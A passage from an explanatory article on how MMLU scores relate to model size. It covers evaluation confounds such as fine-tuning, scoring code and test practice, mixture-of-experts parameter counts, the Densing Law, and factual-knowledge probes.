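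- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned to add, trained repeatedly from different random starting points. On longer numbers, the results fell into distinct clusters even under a continuous measure. When a developer trains only one model of each size, a jump between two sizes could therefore be partly luck.
- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers.

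The last example shows that a real threshold is possible, so not every jump is an illusion. But the task was specially designed, and there's no evidence that MMLU has a similar requirement.

### GPT-3's jump on MMLU

The GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested were probably smaller than they thought. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo list the four available from OpenAI as having 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) had inferred the same sizes from test results. With those sizes and 300 billion training tokens, Hoffmann's formula gives the following losses:

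| Probable size | Predicted loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.45 | 25.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.26 | 24.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.13 | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 2.00 | 43.9% |

Loss fell least at the last of the three steps, where GPT-3's accuracy jumped. An S-curve with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95% can pass through GPT-3's last two scores if its slope, k, is about 26. The same calculation gives 21 for Gopher's last step and 20 for PaLM's, so GPT-3's jump wasn't unusually steep.

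The bottom of the curve is less clear. Extending the S-curve through PaLM's two larger models downwards gives about 32% for PaLM 8B, which scored only 25.4%. This suggests that accuracy rises more sharply at first than the formula allows. The Gopher models suggest a more gradual rise, because the curve through the two largest gives 25.3% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which scored 27.3%. Three or four models per family are too few to determine the exact shape.

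The format of the test probably accounts for much of the flat stretch. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task made accuracy start to rise in weaker models, on both MMLU and GSM8k, and that more fine-tuning data extended this to even weaker ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reached a similar result by adjusting for how much models had practised the kind of task being tested, as distinct from having seen the actual questions. After the adjustment, MMLU scores began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most of the sudden jumps the paper examined disappeared, including some that the choice of scoring rule couldn't explain.

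This fits the scores of the small fine-tuned models, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA. Fine-tuning may have taught them some facts as well as the format, but a 60-million-parameter UnifiedQA model is unlikely to have learned much law or medicine that way. The smaller GPT-3 models had probably stored more knowledge than their scores of about 25% suggest, and the jump to 43.9% partly reflects a new ability to use that knowledge in a few-shot test.

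OpenAI's published GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A model in that range would have helped to show how sudden the change in accuracy was. If accuracy followed the S-curve with a slope of 26, a model with 60 billion parameters would have scored about 36%, whereas with a true threshold it could still have scored 25%.

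## How to compare models of very different sizes

PaLM's score was 2.1 times GPT-2's, but the models differed in more than size. Researchers have measured how much several of the other differences can change an MMLU score, and some can add as many points as a tenfold increase in parameters.

### Fine-tuning before the test

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MMLU under very different conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on UnifiedQA's training data and about 1,800 development and validation questions from MMLU, but gave GPT-3 only five solved examples per subject, in its prompt. If GPT-2 had been tested few-shot and scored 25%, as other small models did, the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have been 18.9 points instead of 11.5. Fine-tuning didn't guarantee a good score, though. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two smaller models, had the same extra training and reached only 27.9% and 27.1%.

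The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA beat GPT-3 by five points after training on other question-answering datasets. It was also scored differently. UnifiedQA writes its answer as text, and Hendrycks and colleagues counted the option that shared the most tokens with that text as its choice. The five-point lead therefore combines the effects of size, training and scoring.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, gives a cleaner measurement because the same model can take the test before and after. Touvron and colleagues list four such pairs, including one for their own model, LLaMA, and one for OPT, an earlier model from the same company, Meta:

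| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 55.1% | 59.6% | 4.5 |
| PaLM 62B, trained for longer | 62.8% | 66.1% | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.4% | 68.9% | 5.5 |

After tuning, OPT 30B scored about the same as untuned GPT-3, which has six times as many parameters. Models that already did well gained much less from tuning, so there's no standard correction to subtract when comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

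### The content of the training text

LLaMA 65B and Chinchilla are almost the same size, and their developers trained both on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their test scores still differ by several points, and in both directions:

| Test | LLaMA 65B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions (64 examples) | 39.9% | 35.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, 64 examples) | 73.0% | 64.6% |

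Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA scored lower on MMLU because it was trained on too few books and academic papers. Its training text included 177 gigabytes of them, while Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM had up to 2 terabytes of books. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by adding books to LLaMA's training text. Brief instruction tuning, which added no books, raised LLaMA's score by 5.5 points, more than its 4.1-point deficit to Chinchilla. Chinchilla might have gained from the same tuning, so this doesn't rule out the explanation based on books, but it shows that a deficit of this size needn't come from missing knowledge.

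Developers can also choose training text with a test in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that uses a simple classifier to rank documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions, then keeps the top 10% of the text. The resulting model can have the same parameter count and token count as one trained on ordinary web pages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that much training data is considered "high-quality" because of this resemblance. The best dataset in DataComp-LM, a public competition, came from a filter that used a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text.

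### Prompts and scoring code

The program that runs the test can matter as much as the model. Users of a public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores there were far below the published ones. The company that ran the leaderboard traced the problem to the scoring code, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. Three widely used programs scored the same questions in different ways:

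- The original code from MMLU's creators takes the most probable of the four letters.
- HELM, from Stanford University, requires the right letter to be the model's top choice among all possible tokens. If the model would rather continue with some other word, it gets no credit.
- The Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, at that time compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

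The prompts differed slightly too. The Harness left out the opening line that names the subject, for example. The scores came out as follows:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower with the Harness than with the original code, and Falcon 40B moved from third place to first. The choice of code also changed how much accuracy appeared to improve with size. LLaMA 65B, which has almost ten times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, outscored it by 28.5 points with the original code but by only 14.6 with the Harness.

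Published tables can mix these methods. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-NeoX at 33.6%, close to its Harness score and seven points above its score with the original code, but their LLaMA figures match those from the original code. A reader of that table would think GPT-NeoX had learned something useful for MMLU, but it scores barely above chance with the original code.

A model's MMLU score can differ between evaluations even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) retested 25 models with the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. The resulting scores differed from the developers' by 1.6 points on average and 5.0 at most. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower than their developers had reported. The standard prompts may partly explain this, since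 the Claude models needed special formatting or an extra instruction to answer with a single letter.

### Practice and contamination

If test questions leak into the training text, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Developers try to avoid this, which is called contamination. Training on other questions of the same type is legitimate, but it also raises scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA, for examples of the tasks in its tests. It concluded that even small sets of such examples can improve results meant to show how a model performs without training on the task.

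Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of practice on 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the MMLU scores:

accuracy = 25% + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × R

C is training compute, c is the level at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is the slope after that. R is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The estimated lead is about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

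The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. Older models with the extra training outperformed older models without it by about as much as the newer models had.

Contamination is a less likely explanation for that lead. Newer models had no lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, where testers usually compare the probabilities of the answer texts without showing the model a lettered list. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those questions in MMLU's lettered format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers removed the letters from MMLU, the lead there disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so newer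 models seem to have been better at lettered multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

The 100,000 practice questions can't have taught the older models much law or medicine, because the questions are mostly about reading comprehension, as Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. The concern that practice might teach models new facts applies more strongly to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, which used MMLU's test questions for practice and its validation questions for the test.

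The effect of scale was clearer after fine-tuning on practice examples. Among the older models, a linear fit to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance, which would have suggested that making Pythia bigger achieved nothing, and Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at any given compute. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

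Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, though not MMLU. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training questions raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on 88% of pairs on average instead of 76%. A single underlying factor, which rose with training compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

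Practising before a test doesn't remove every difference between models. Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning, which led by an average of 27 points on published scores. They then gave every model one solved example and let it practise on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The average lead almost vanished, but models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead. This is a good sign for the method, because it would be useless for comparing models if it made them all look equal.

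Even if every model gets the same amount of fine-tuning before the test, the tester must still choose the data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

### Total, active and effective parameters

Parameter count can be ambiguous. GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM are dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, in some of its layers, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has about 47 billion parameters in total but uses only about 13 billion for any one token.

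In the tests by Mai and Liang, Mixtral scored 71.7%, Llama 2 70B scored 69.5% and Llama 2 13B scored 55.4%. Mixtral slightly outperformed Llama 2 70B, which has one and a half times as many total parameters. It outperformed Llama 2 13B, which has about as many parameters as Mixtral has active, by 16 points. Mixtral is also newer and was trained on different text, so neither comparison isolates the effect of its design.

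Active parameters determine computation, so the usual formula for training compute still works if N is the active count, as in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). Memory depends on the total count, because the router may send the next token to any expert.

The loss of a mixture-of-experts model depends on both its total and active parameter counts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives a formula for loss that includes both counts and the number of training tokens. To separate the effects of the two counts, its experiments held the total fixed while making the experts fewer and larger. Loss followed a power law in the active count, but only while the active share of the model was small.

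A theoretical analysis gives total size a much smaller role. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a limit on a model's error with three terms:

error ≲ N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act/n + R/n

N_act is the active parameter count, n is the number of training examples, β is the smoothness of the pattern to learn, and d is the number of dimensions the data really varies in. The first term falls as the active part of the model grows, while the second rises because a bigger active part needs more data. Balancing the two gives an error proportional to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the same as for a dense model of the active size. R measures how hard it is to learn where to send each token. It grows with k × ln(eM/k), where M is the number of experts and k is the number each token uses. With k at 2, going from 8 experts to 64 makes the expert layers eight times bigger but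 less than doubles R.

Factual knowledge is different, because nobody can deduce a museum's founding year from a pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. MMLU has many factual questions but also many that require reasoning, so neither count is clearly the right one to use.

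Li also estimates an effective count, meaning the size of a typical open model that would know as many facts. Li converts a score into this number using a line fitted to 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The 90% range is about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 300 billion has a range of roughly 100 to 900 billion. The estimate is also too low for models that refuse to answer some questions. It is useful for placing closed models on a scale, but too imprecise to tell whether one is twice as big as another. Capability density divides one kind of effective size by actual size, so it measures efficiency instead.

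### Reasoning at answer time

A model can also score higher by doing more work on each question. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.04% on MMLU with GPT-4's result from an ordinary five-shot test. Mai and Liang point out that Gemini Ultra scored only 83.7% on that kind of test. To get the higher score, the model wrote out its reasoning several times, and the testers used the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. This cut the error rate by almost two-fifths without adding parameters.

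Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text, shows how repeated attempts can substitute for size. Touvron and colleagues list its scores on GSM8k with a single answer and with a majority vote:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 62B | 52.4% | 68.5% | 100 |
| Minerva 540B | 68.5% | 78.5% | 40 |

With a vote over 100 answers, the 62-billion-parameter model exactly matched the score of a single answer from a model nearly nine times its size. Those 100 answers take about 11 times as much computation as the larger model's one, if all the answers are equally long. Voting also reduced the larger model's lead from 16 points to 10. A comparison of sizes should therefore allow both models the same number of attempts and the same amount of reasoning, or report how much computation each one used.

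### Choosing a yardstick

Researchers can compare models by parameters, training compute, loss or the cost of an answer, and each yardstick suits a different question:

| Yardstick | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How much does a bigger model gain under the same recipe? | Amount and content of training text |
| Training compute | How much performance did a training budget buy? | Content of the text, cost of use |
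| Loss on a common text | Which model predicts text better? | Skills learned in fine-tuning |
| Cost per answer | Which model is cheaper to use for a given quality? | Cost of training |

Comparing models by parameter count can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, and that the two used similar amounts of training compute. The newer model is about nine times more efficient by parameter count, but hardly more efficient by training compute.

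Training compute is the best of the four measures for comparing returns to investment across models from different developers. It accounts for both model size and length of training, and it explained 95% of the variation among the older models after equal practice. Parameter counts work best for comparing models within a family, such as Gopher, where DeepMind trained every size on the same data.

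Losses per token aren't directly comparable when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 2.2 and averages 5 bytes. Dividing each loss by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing again by the bytes per token gives 0.72 bits per byte for the first model and 0.63 for the second. The second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

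The common text also has to be new to both models. Zhang and colleagues used articles, papers and forum posts from 2025, written after the release of every model they tested. For models without instruction tuning, loss on this text before any practice predicted benchmark rankings after practice well, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to improve test scores while making general text prediction worse.

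The compute needed for an answer is roughly two operations per active parameter for every token the model processes, a third of the figure for training. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (4.2 trillion for Chinchilla), using it has taken as much compute as training it. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for minimizing training compute. Touvron and colleagues did so with LLaMA. They note that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but that their own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

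### A procedure, applied to Chinchilla and PaLM

A fair comparison of two published scores takes five steps:

1. Decide what the comparison is meant to show, and pick the yardstick that fits.
2. Check that both models had the same fine-tuning, prompt, scoring code, averaging method and room to reason.
3. List the differences in total and active parameters, training tokens, compute and training text.
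4. Compare the gap in scores with the variation that testing alone can produce.
5. Look for a third model that shares most of its recipe with one of the two, to separate the effect of size from everything else.

PaLM 540B and Chinchilla 70B are a good case, because their scores seem to show that a huge increase in size bought almost nothing:

| | Chinchilla | PaLM | PaLM relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
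| Parameters | 70 billion | 540 billion | × 7.7 |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 780 billion | × 0.56 |
| Training compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | × 4.3 |
| Operations per token in use | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² | × 7.7 |
| MMLU score | 67.5% | 69.3% | + 1.8 points |

Chinchilla and PaLM are both dense models, and both were tested under similar conditions, five-shot and without fine-tuning or written reasoning. But DeepMind tested Chinchilla and Google tested PaLM, and the two models were trained on different text.

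PaLM's and Chinchilla's scores by subject group were also averaged differently. PaLM's four group scores combine to 69.3% if every subject counts equally, while Chinchilla's combine to 67.5% only if every question counts equally. About half of the humanities questions come from professional law and moral scenarios, which are hard for these models, so counting by question lowers Chinchilla's humanities score. PaLM's 13.4-point lead in the humanities is therefore probably mostly an artefact of the averaging. The overall gap hardly changes, because Chinchilla's average over subjects, which Hoffmann and colleagues also report, is 67.6%.

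The 1.8-point gap has a standard error of less than 0.6 points, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Differences in how the models were tested are a more serious concern, because nine scores moved by 1.8 points or more when Mai and Liang retested their 25 models. Other tests suggest that PaLM was somewhat better than Chinchilla. Touvron and colleagues report that it beat Chinchilla by 0.5 to 6.2 points on Natural Questions and four tests of common sense and reading.

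The version of PaLM 62B that Google trained for longer helps separate the effect of size from other differences between models. It is slightly smaller than Chinchilla and was trained on nearly as many tokens, about 1.3 trillion, but it scored 62.8%, which is 4.7 points lower. Since the two models are so similar in size and tokens, most of that gap must come from the training text, the training methods or the testing. PaLM 540B scored 6.5 points higher than this version of PaLM 62B, with almost nine times as many parameters but only about three-fifths as many tokens. The difference between these two gaps is PaLM 540B's 1.8-point lead over Chinchilla.

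So the comparison doesn't show that having 7.7 times as many parameters adds only 1.8 points. Under Google's recipe, the larger model scored 6.5 points higher than the smaller one despite training on less text, and the gap would probably have been wider if both had trained on the same amount. Even 6.5 points is a small gain for about five times the training compute.

Chinchilla nearly matched PaLM's MMLU score with less than a quarter of the training compute and about an eighth of the computation per token in use. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from DeepMind's balance between model size and data, and how much from its training text or its testing. Giving both models equal practice and scoring them with the same program would help settle that, but neither company has released its model for others to test.

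## Why later models reached the same scores with fewer parameters

In February 2023, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% on MMLU, against 43.9% for GPT-3, with about a thirteenth of the parameters. Both scores are five-shot. UnifiedQA had beaten GPT-3 in 2020 with 11 billion parameters, but only after fine-tuning. The table below lists LLaMA-13B and some of the later open models that passed GPT-3 or PaLM. Llama 2's score comes from the retest by Mai and Liang, and the developers reported the others.

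| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score | Model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (Meta) | February 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9% | GPT-3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 47.5% | GPT-3 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 69.5% | PaLM |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 71.3% | PaLM |
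| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 73.0% | PaLM |

Qwen2.5 0.5B has about 350 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, and Qwen3 4B has 135 times fewer than PaLM.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, published in March 2022, scored 67.5% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 named as the smallest model to score above 60% in 2024, has 3.8 billion, an 18-fold reduction. The widely quoted figure of 142-fold is too high because it starts from Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The AI Index named PaLM as the smallest model to score above 60% in 2022, but Chinchilla was smaller and was published shortly before it.

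Measuring the reduction from PaLM instead of Chinchilla makes progress look much faster than it was. The 142-fold reduction from PaLM to Phi-3-mini in two years implies that the size needed for the score halved every 3.4 months. Starting from Chinchilla, it halved about every six months. Phi-3-mini had also been instruction-tuned, unlike the other two models. Still, the reduction is real and large, since Microsoft reported a score of 68.8% for Phi-3-mini, higher than Chinchilla's and within a point of PaLM's.

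### Where the savings came from

More training text is the best-understood cause. LLaMA-13B was trained on 77 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. With the corrected constants, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.10 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, 2.05 for the same model trained on LLaMA's trillion, and 2.01 for GPT-3 itself. By this estimate, the extra text offset a little over half of the increase in loss from LLaMA-13B's smaller size, or about five-sixths with the original constants. LLaMA-13B also needed a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

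The rest of the gap, and LLaMA-13B's three-point lead, must have come from something other than the number of parameters and training tokens. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise web pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. They also adopted two design changes from models newer than GPT-3, one to the feed-forward layers and one to how the model represents word order. They didn't measure how much each change contributed.

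Phi-3-mini is a more extreme case. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.04 to 2.10, depending on the constants. That is worse than GPT-3's predicted loss, yet Phi-3-mini scored 25 points higher on MMLU, so more text can't explain the gain. Microsoft credited the training data, a mixture of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other language models.

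Training on the output of a larger model is one form of distillation. In another, the small model learns to copy the probabilities the larger one gives to each possible next token, which are more informative than the single token that came next in the text. But distillation doesn't always make better use of parameters. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared five small models with the larger ones they were distilled or cut down from. Only one, Gemma 2 9B, did better for its size than its parent. The researchers suspected that the developers hadn't trained the small models for long enough.

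Further training after the main run also raises scores, especially for weak models. Instruction tuning added between 3 and 17 MMLU points to the four models listed by Touvron and colleagues. Newer models also had more practice with exam-style questions, which added about seven points in the comparison by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. At the rate of improvement between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, a seven-point gain took a 2.6-fold increase in size, so practice alone could raise a model's score as much as making it two or three times as big.

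These estimates can't simply be multiplied, because the causes overlap. For example, Phi-3-mini's machine-written text counts as better data, as distillation and probably as exam practice.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 study that better methods had together halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months, a reduction of nearly two-thirds a year. The number of parameters needed fell faster than this, so part of that fall did not reduce training compute. Developers made up for the smaller size of their models by training them for longer.

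### The frontier after GPT-4

The leading models shrank as well. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. On that trend, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. But Erdil (2024) estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

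Neither company had published a size, so Erdil estimated it from speed and price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of the cost of running such systems on Nvidia's H200 chips, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but he warns that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The open models of the time were also evidence that a smaller model could match GPT-4. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4.

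Erdil gives several reasons why later models had fewer parameters. Demand after ChatGPT was much higher than developers had expected, so reducing the cost of answering users mattered more than reducing the cost of training. Developers also switched from Kaplan's scaling advice to Hoffmann's, which favored smaller models trained on more data, and were probably distilling large models that they never released. Models that reason before answering may write ten tokens for every one the user sees, which made speed more important. Developers could also use compute to generate better training data instead of training bigger models.

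Developers could switch to Hoffmann's advice only once, and Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be bigger than GPT-4.

Public information about model sizes in late 2026 fits that forecast but doesn't confirm it. The leading closed developers still keep their parameter counts secret. In mid-2026, Li estimated the effective sizes of many closed models from their recall of obscure facts. The estimates were 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 to 11 trillion for Claude Fable 5. Both ranges include GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. They are also extrapolations, since only two of the open models used to calibrate the method had more than a trillion parameters, and the larger, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. The same method would put GPT-4 at about 620 billion, about a third of the reported figure.

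### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast models were getting more out of each parameter. They called the result the Densing Law, by analogy with Moore's law about the density of transistors on a chip. The calculation has five steps:

1. Train a set of reference models. Theirs had six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and all learned from the same text collection. The researchers measured each model's loss on worked answers to the test questions and fitted a formula with one term for size and one for training tokens.
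2. Fit an S-curve that converts loss to test score. The reference models were too weak for this, since most scored no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger models from their own MiniCPM family.
3. Find the effective size of the model being studied. This is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score after training on 1 trillion tokens.
4. Divide the effective size by the actual size to get the capability density. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.
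5. Plot the highest density achieved so far against the date, and fit ln(density) = A × t + B, where t is the time in days.

Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the growth rate A was about 0.007 per day, so the highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1 in February 2023, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B reached about 3 in 2024. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall about 11-fold in a year.

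The law describes the models with the highest density at a given time, not typical models. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of its time but had a lower density than several small models.

The cost of using models fell even faster. Xiao and colleagues compared models at least as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The price of a million tokens fell 267-fold, from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. Part of the drop came from smaller models, and much of the rest came from more efficient software for running them.

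Because step 3 always gives the reference model 1 trillion tokens, while the model being studied may have had many more, longer training counts as higher density. According to Hoffmann's formula, again with the corrected constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta trained Llama 3, should have the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 2.9 without any improvement in data or design, and its training would have taken five times as much compute as the larger model's. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in the LessWrong post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, ask whether the whole law could come from developers using ever more compute to train small models. It probably couldn't, because algorithmic progress has also cut the compute needed for a given loss, but density is still a poor measure of training efficiency.

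The measured growth rate of density also depends on the benchmarks and the period. Besides MMLU, Xiao and colleagues used two tests of programming, one of mathematics and one of difficult reasoning, none of which mainly tests what a model knows. They acknowledge that different benchmarks or reference models would give a different growth rate. On MMLU alone, density doubled every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards.

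Contamination and exam practice could inflate the growth further. Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models for this reason, but many developers mix fine-tuning data into the main training run, and the study doesn't correct for that. If practice gave newer models a lead of seven points here too, more than one of the apparent doublings could come from familiarity with the test. Several doublings would remain, so practice can explain only part of the trend.

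### Facts that a model has to store

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests whether the Densing Law also applies to factual knowledge. Li argues that it shouldn't, because a model has to store each fact, such as a museum's founding year, separately. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn one general method of addition and use it on every sum, so better training can fit more arithmetic into fewer parameters.

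A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so specifying one takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500). Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each date takes up two to five parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Phi-3-mini could hold at most 15 billion bits, or 1.7 billion dates if it stored nothing else. PaLM's limit would be 142 times higher.

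This argument gives an upper limit, but models may be far below it. If a model's training text rarely mentions obscure museums, the model could learn about more of them from better text, without any extra parameters. Finding out whether newer models know more for their size therefore requires measurement.

Each of Li's seven levels of obscurity has 200 questions. Most of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer science researchers. A model had to name each researcher's field and also a paper, system, institution or co-author, because it could easily guess the field. A model's overall score is the average of its seven levels, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. The table compares two open models:

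| Level | Example question | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | When was the Battle of Hastings? | 51% | 96% |
| 4 | When was the journal *Cancer* first published? | 26% | 89% |
| 5 | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 3% | 64% |
| 6 | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 1% | 23% |
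| 7 | In what country is Tadekho Hill? | 1% | 10% |

The small model recalls common facts almost as well as a model more than 80 times its size. The gap is very large at levels 4 and 5, then shrinks at higher levels because neither model recalls much.

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the overall score rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. To look for progress over time, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to both size and release date. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 points a month (95% range −0.04 to 0.33), which was not statistically significant. If facts per parameter had doubled every 3.5 months, the score would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

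There may still have been some progress. Without the six models below a billion parameters, the estimate rises to 0.20 points a month and is close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). But even at 0.33 points a month, the model size needed for a given score would have fallen only 1.9-fold in a year, compared with 11-fold under the Densing Law.

The result also depends on counting all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters. When Li counted only the active ones, scores rose by 0.84 points a month, because newer models are more often mixture-of-experts models. Developers have therefore found ways to get more factual knowledge from the same amount of computation, but not from the same amount of memory.

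Letting a model reason before it answers raised the average score by only 2.3 points across 30 models tested with and without reasoning. The benefit was largest at levels 3 and 4 and disappeared at level 7. Reasoning seems to help a model retrieve a fact it stored imperfectly, but it can't supply one the model never stored.

### Doubts about the factual test

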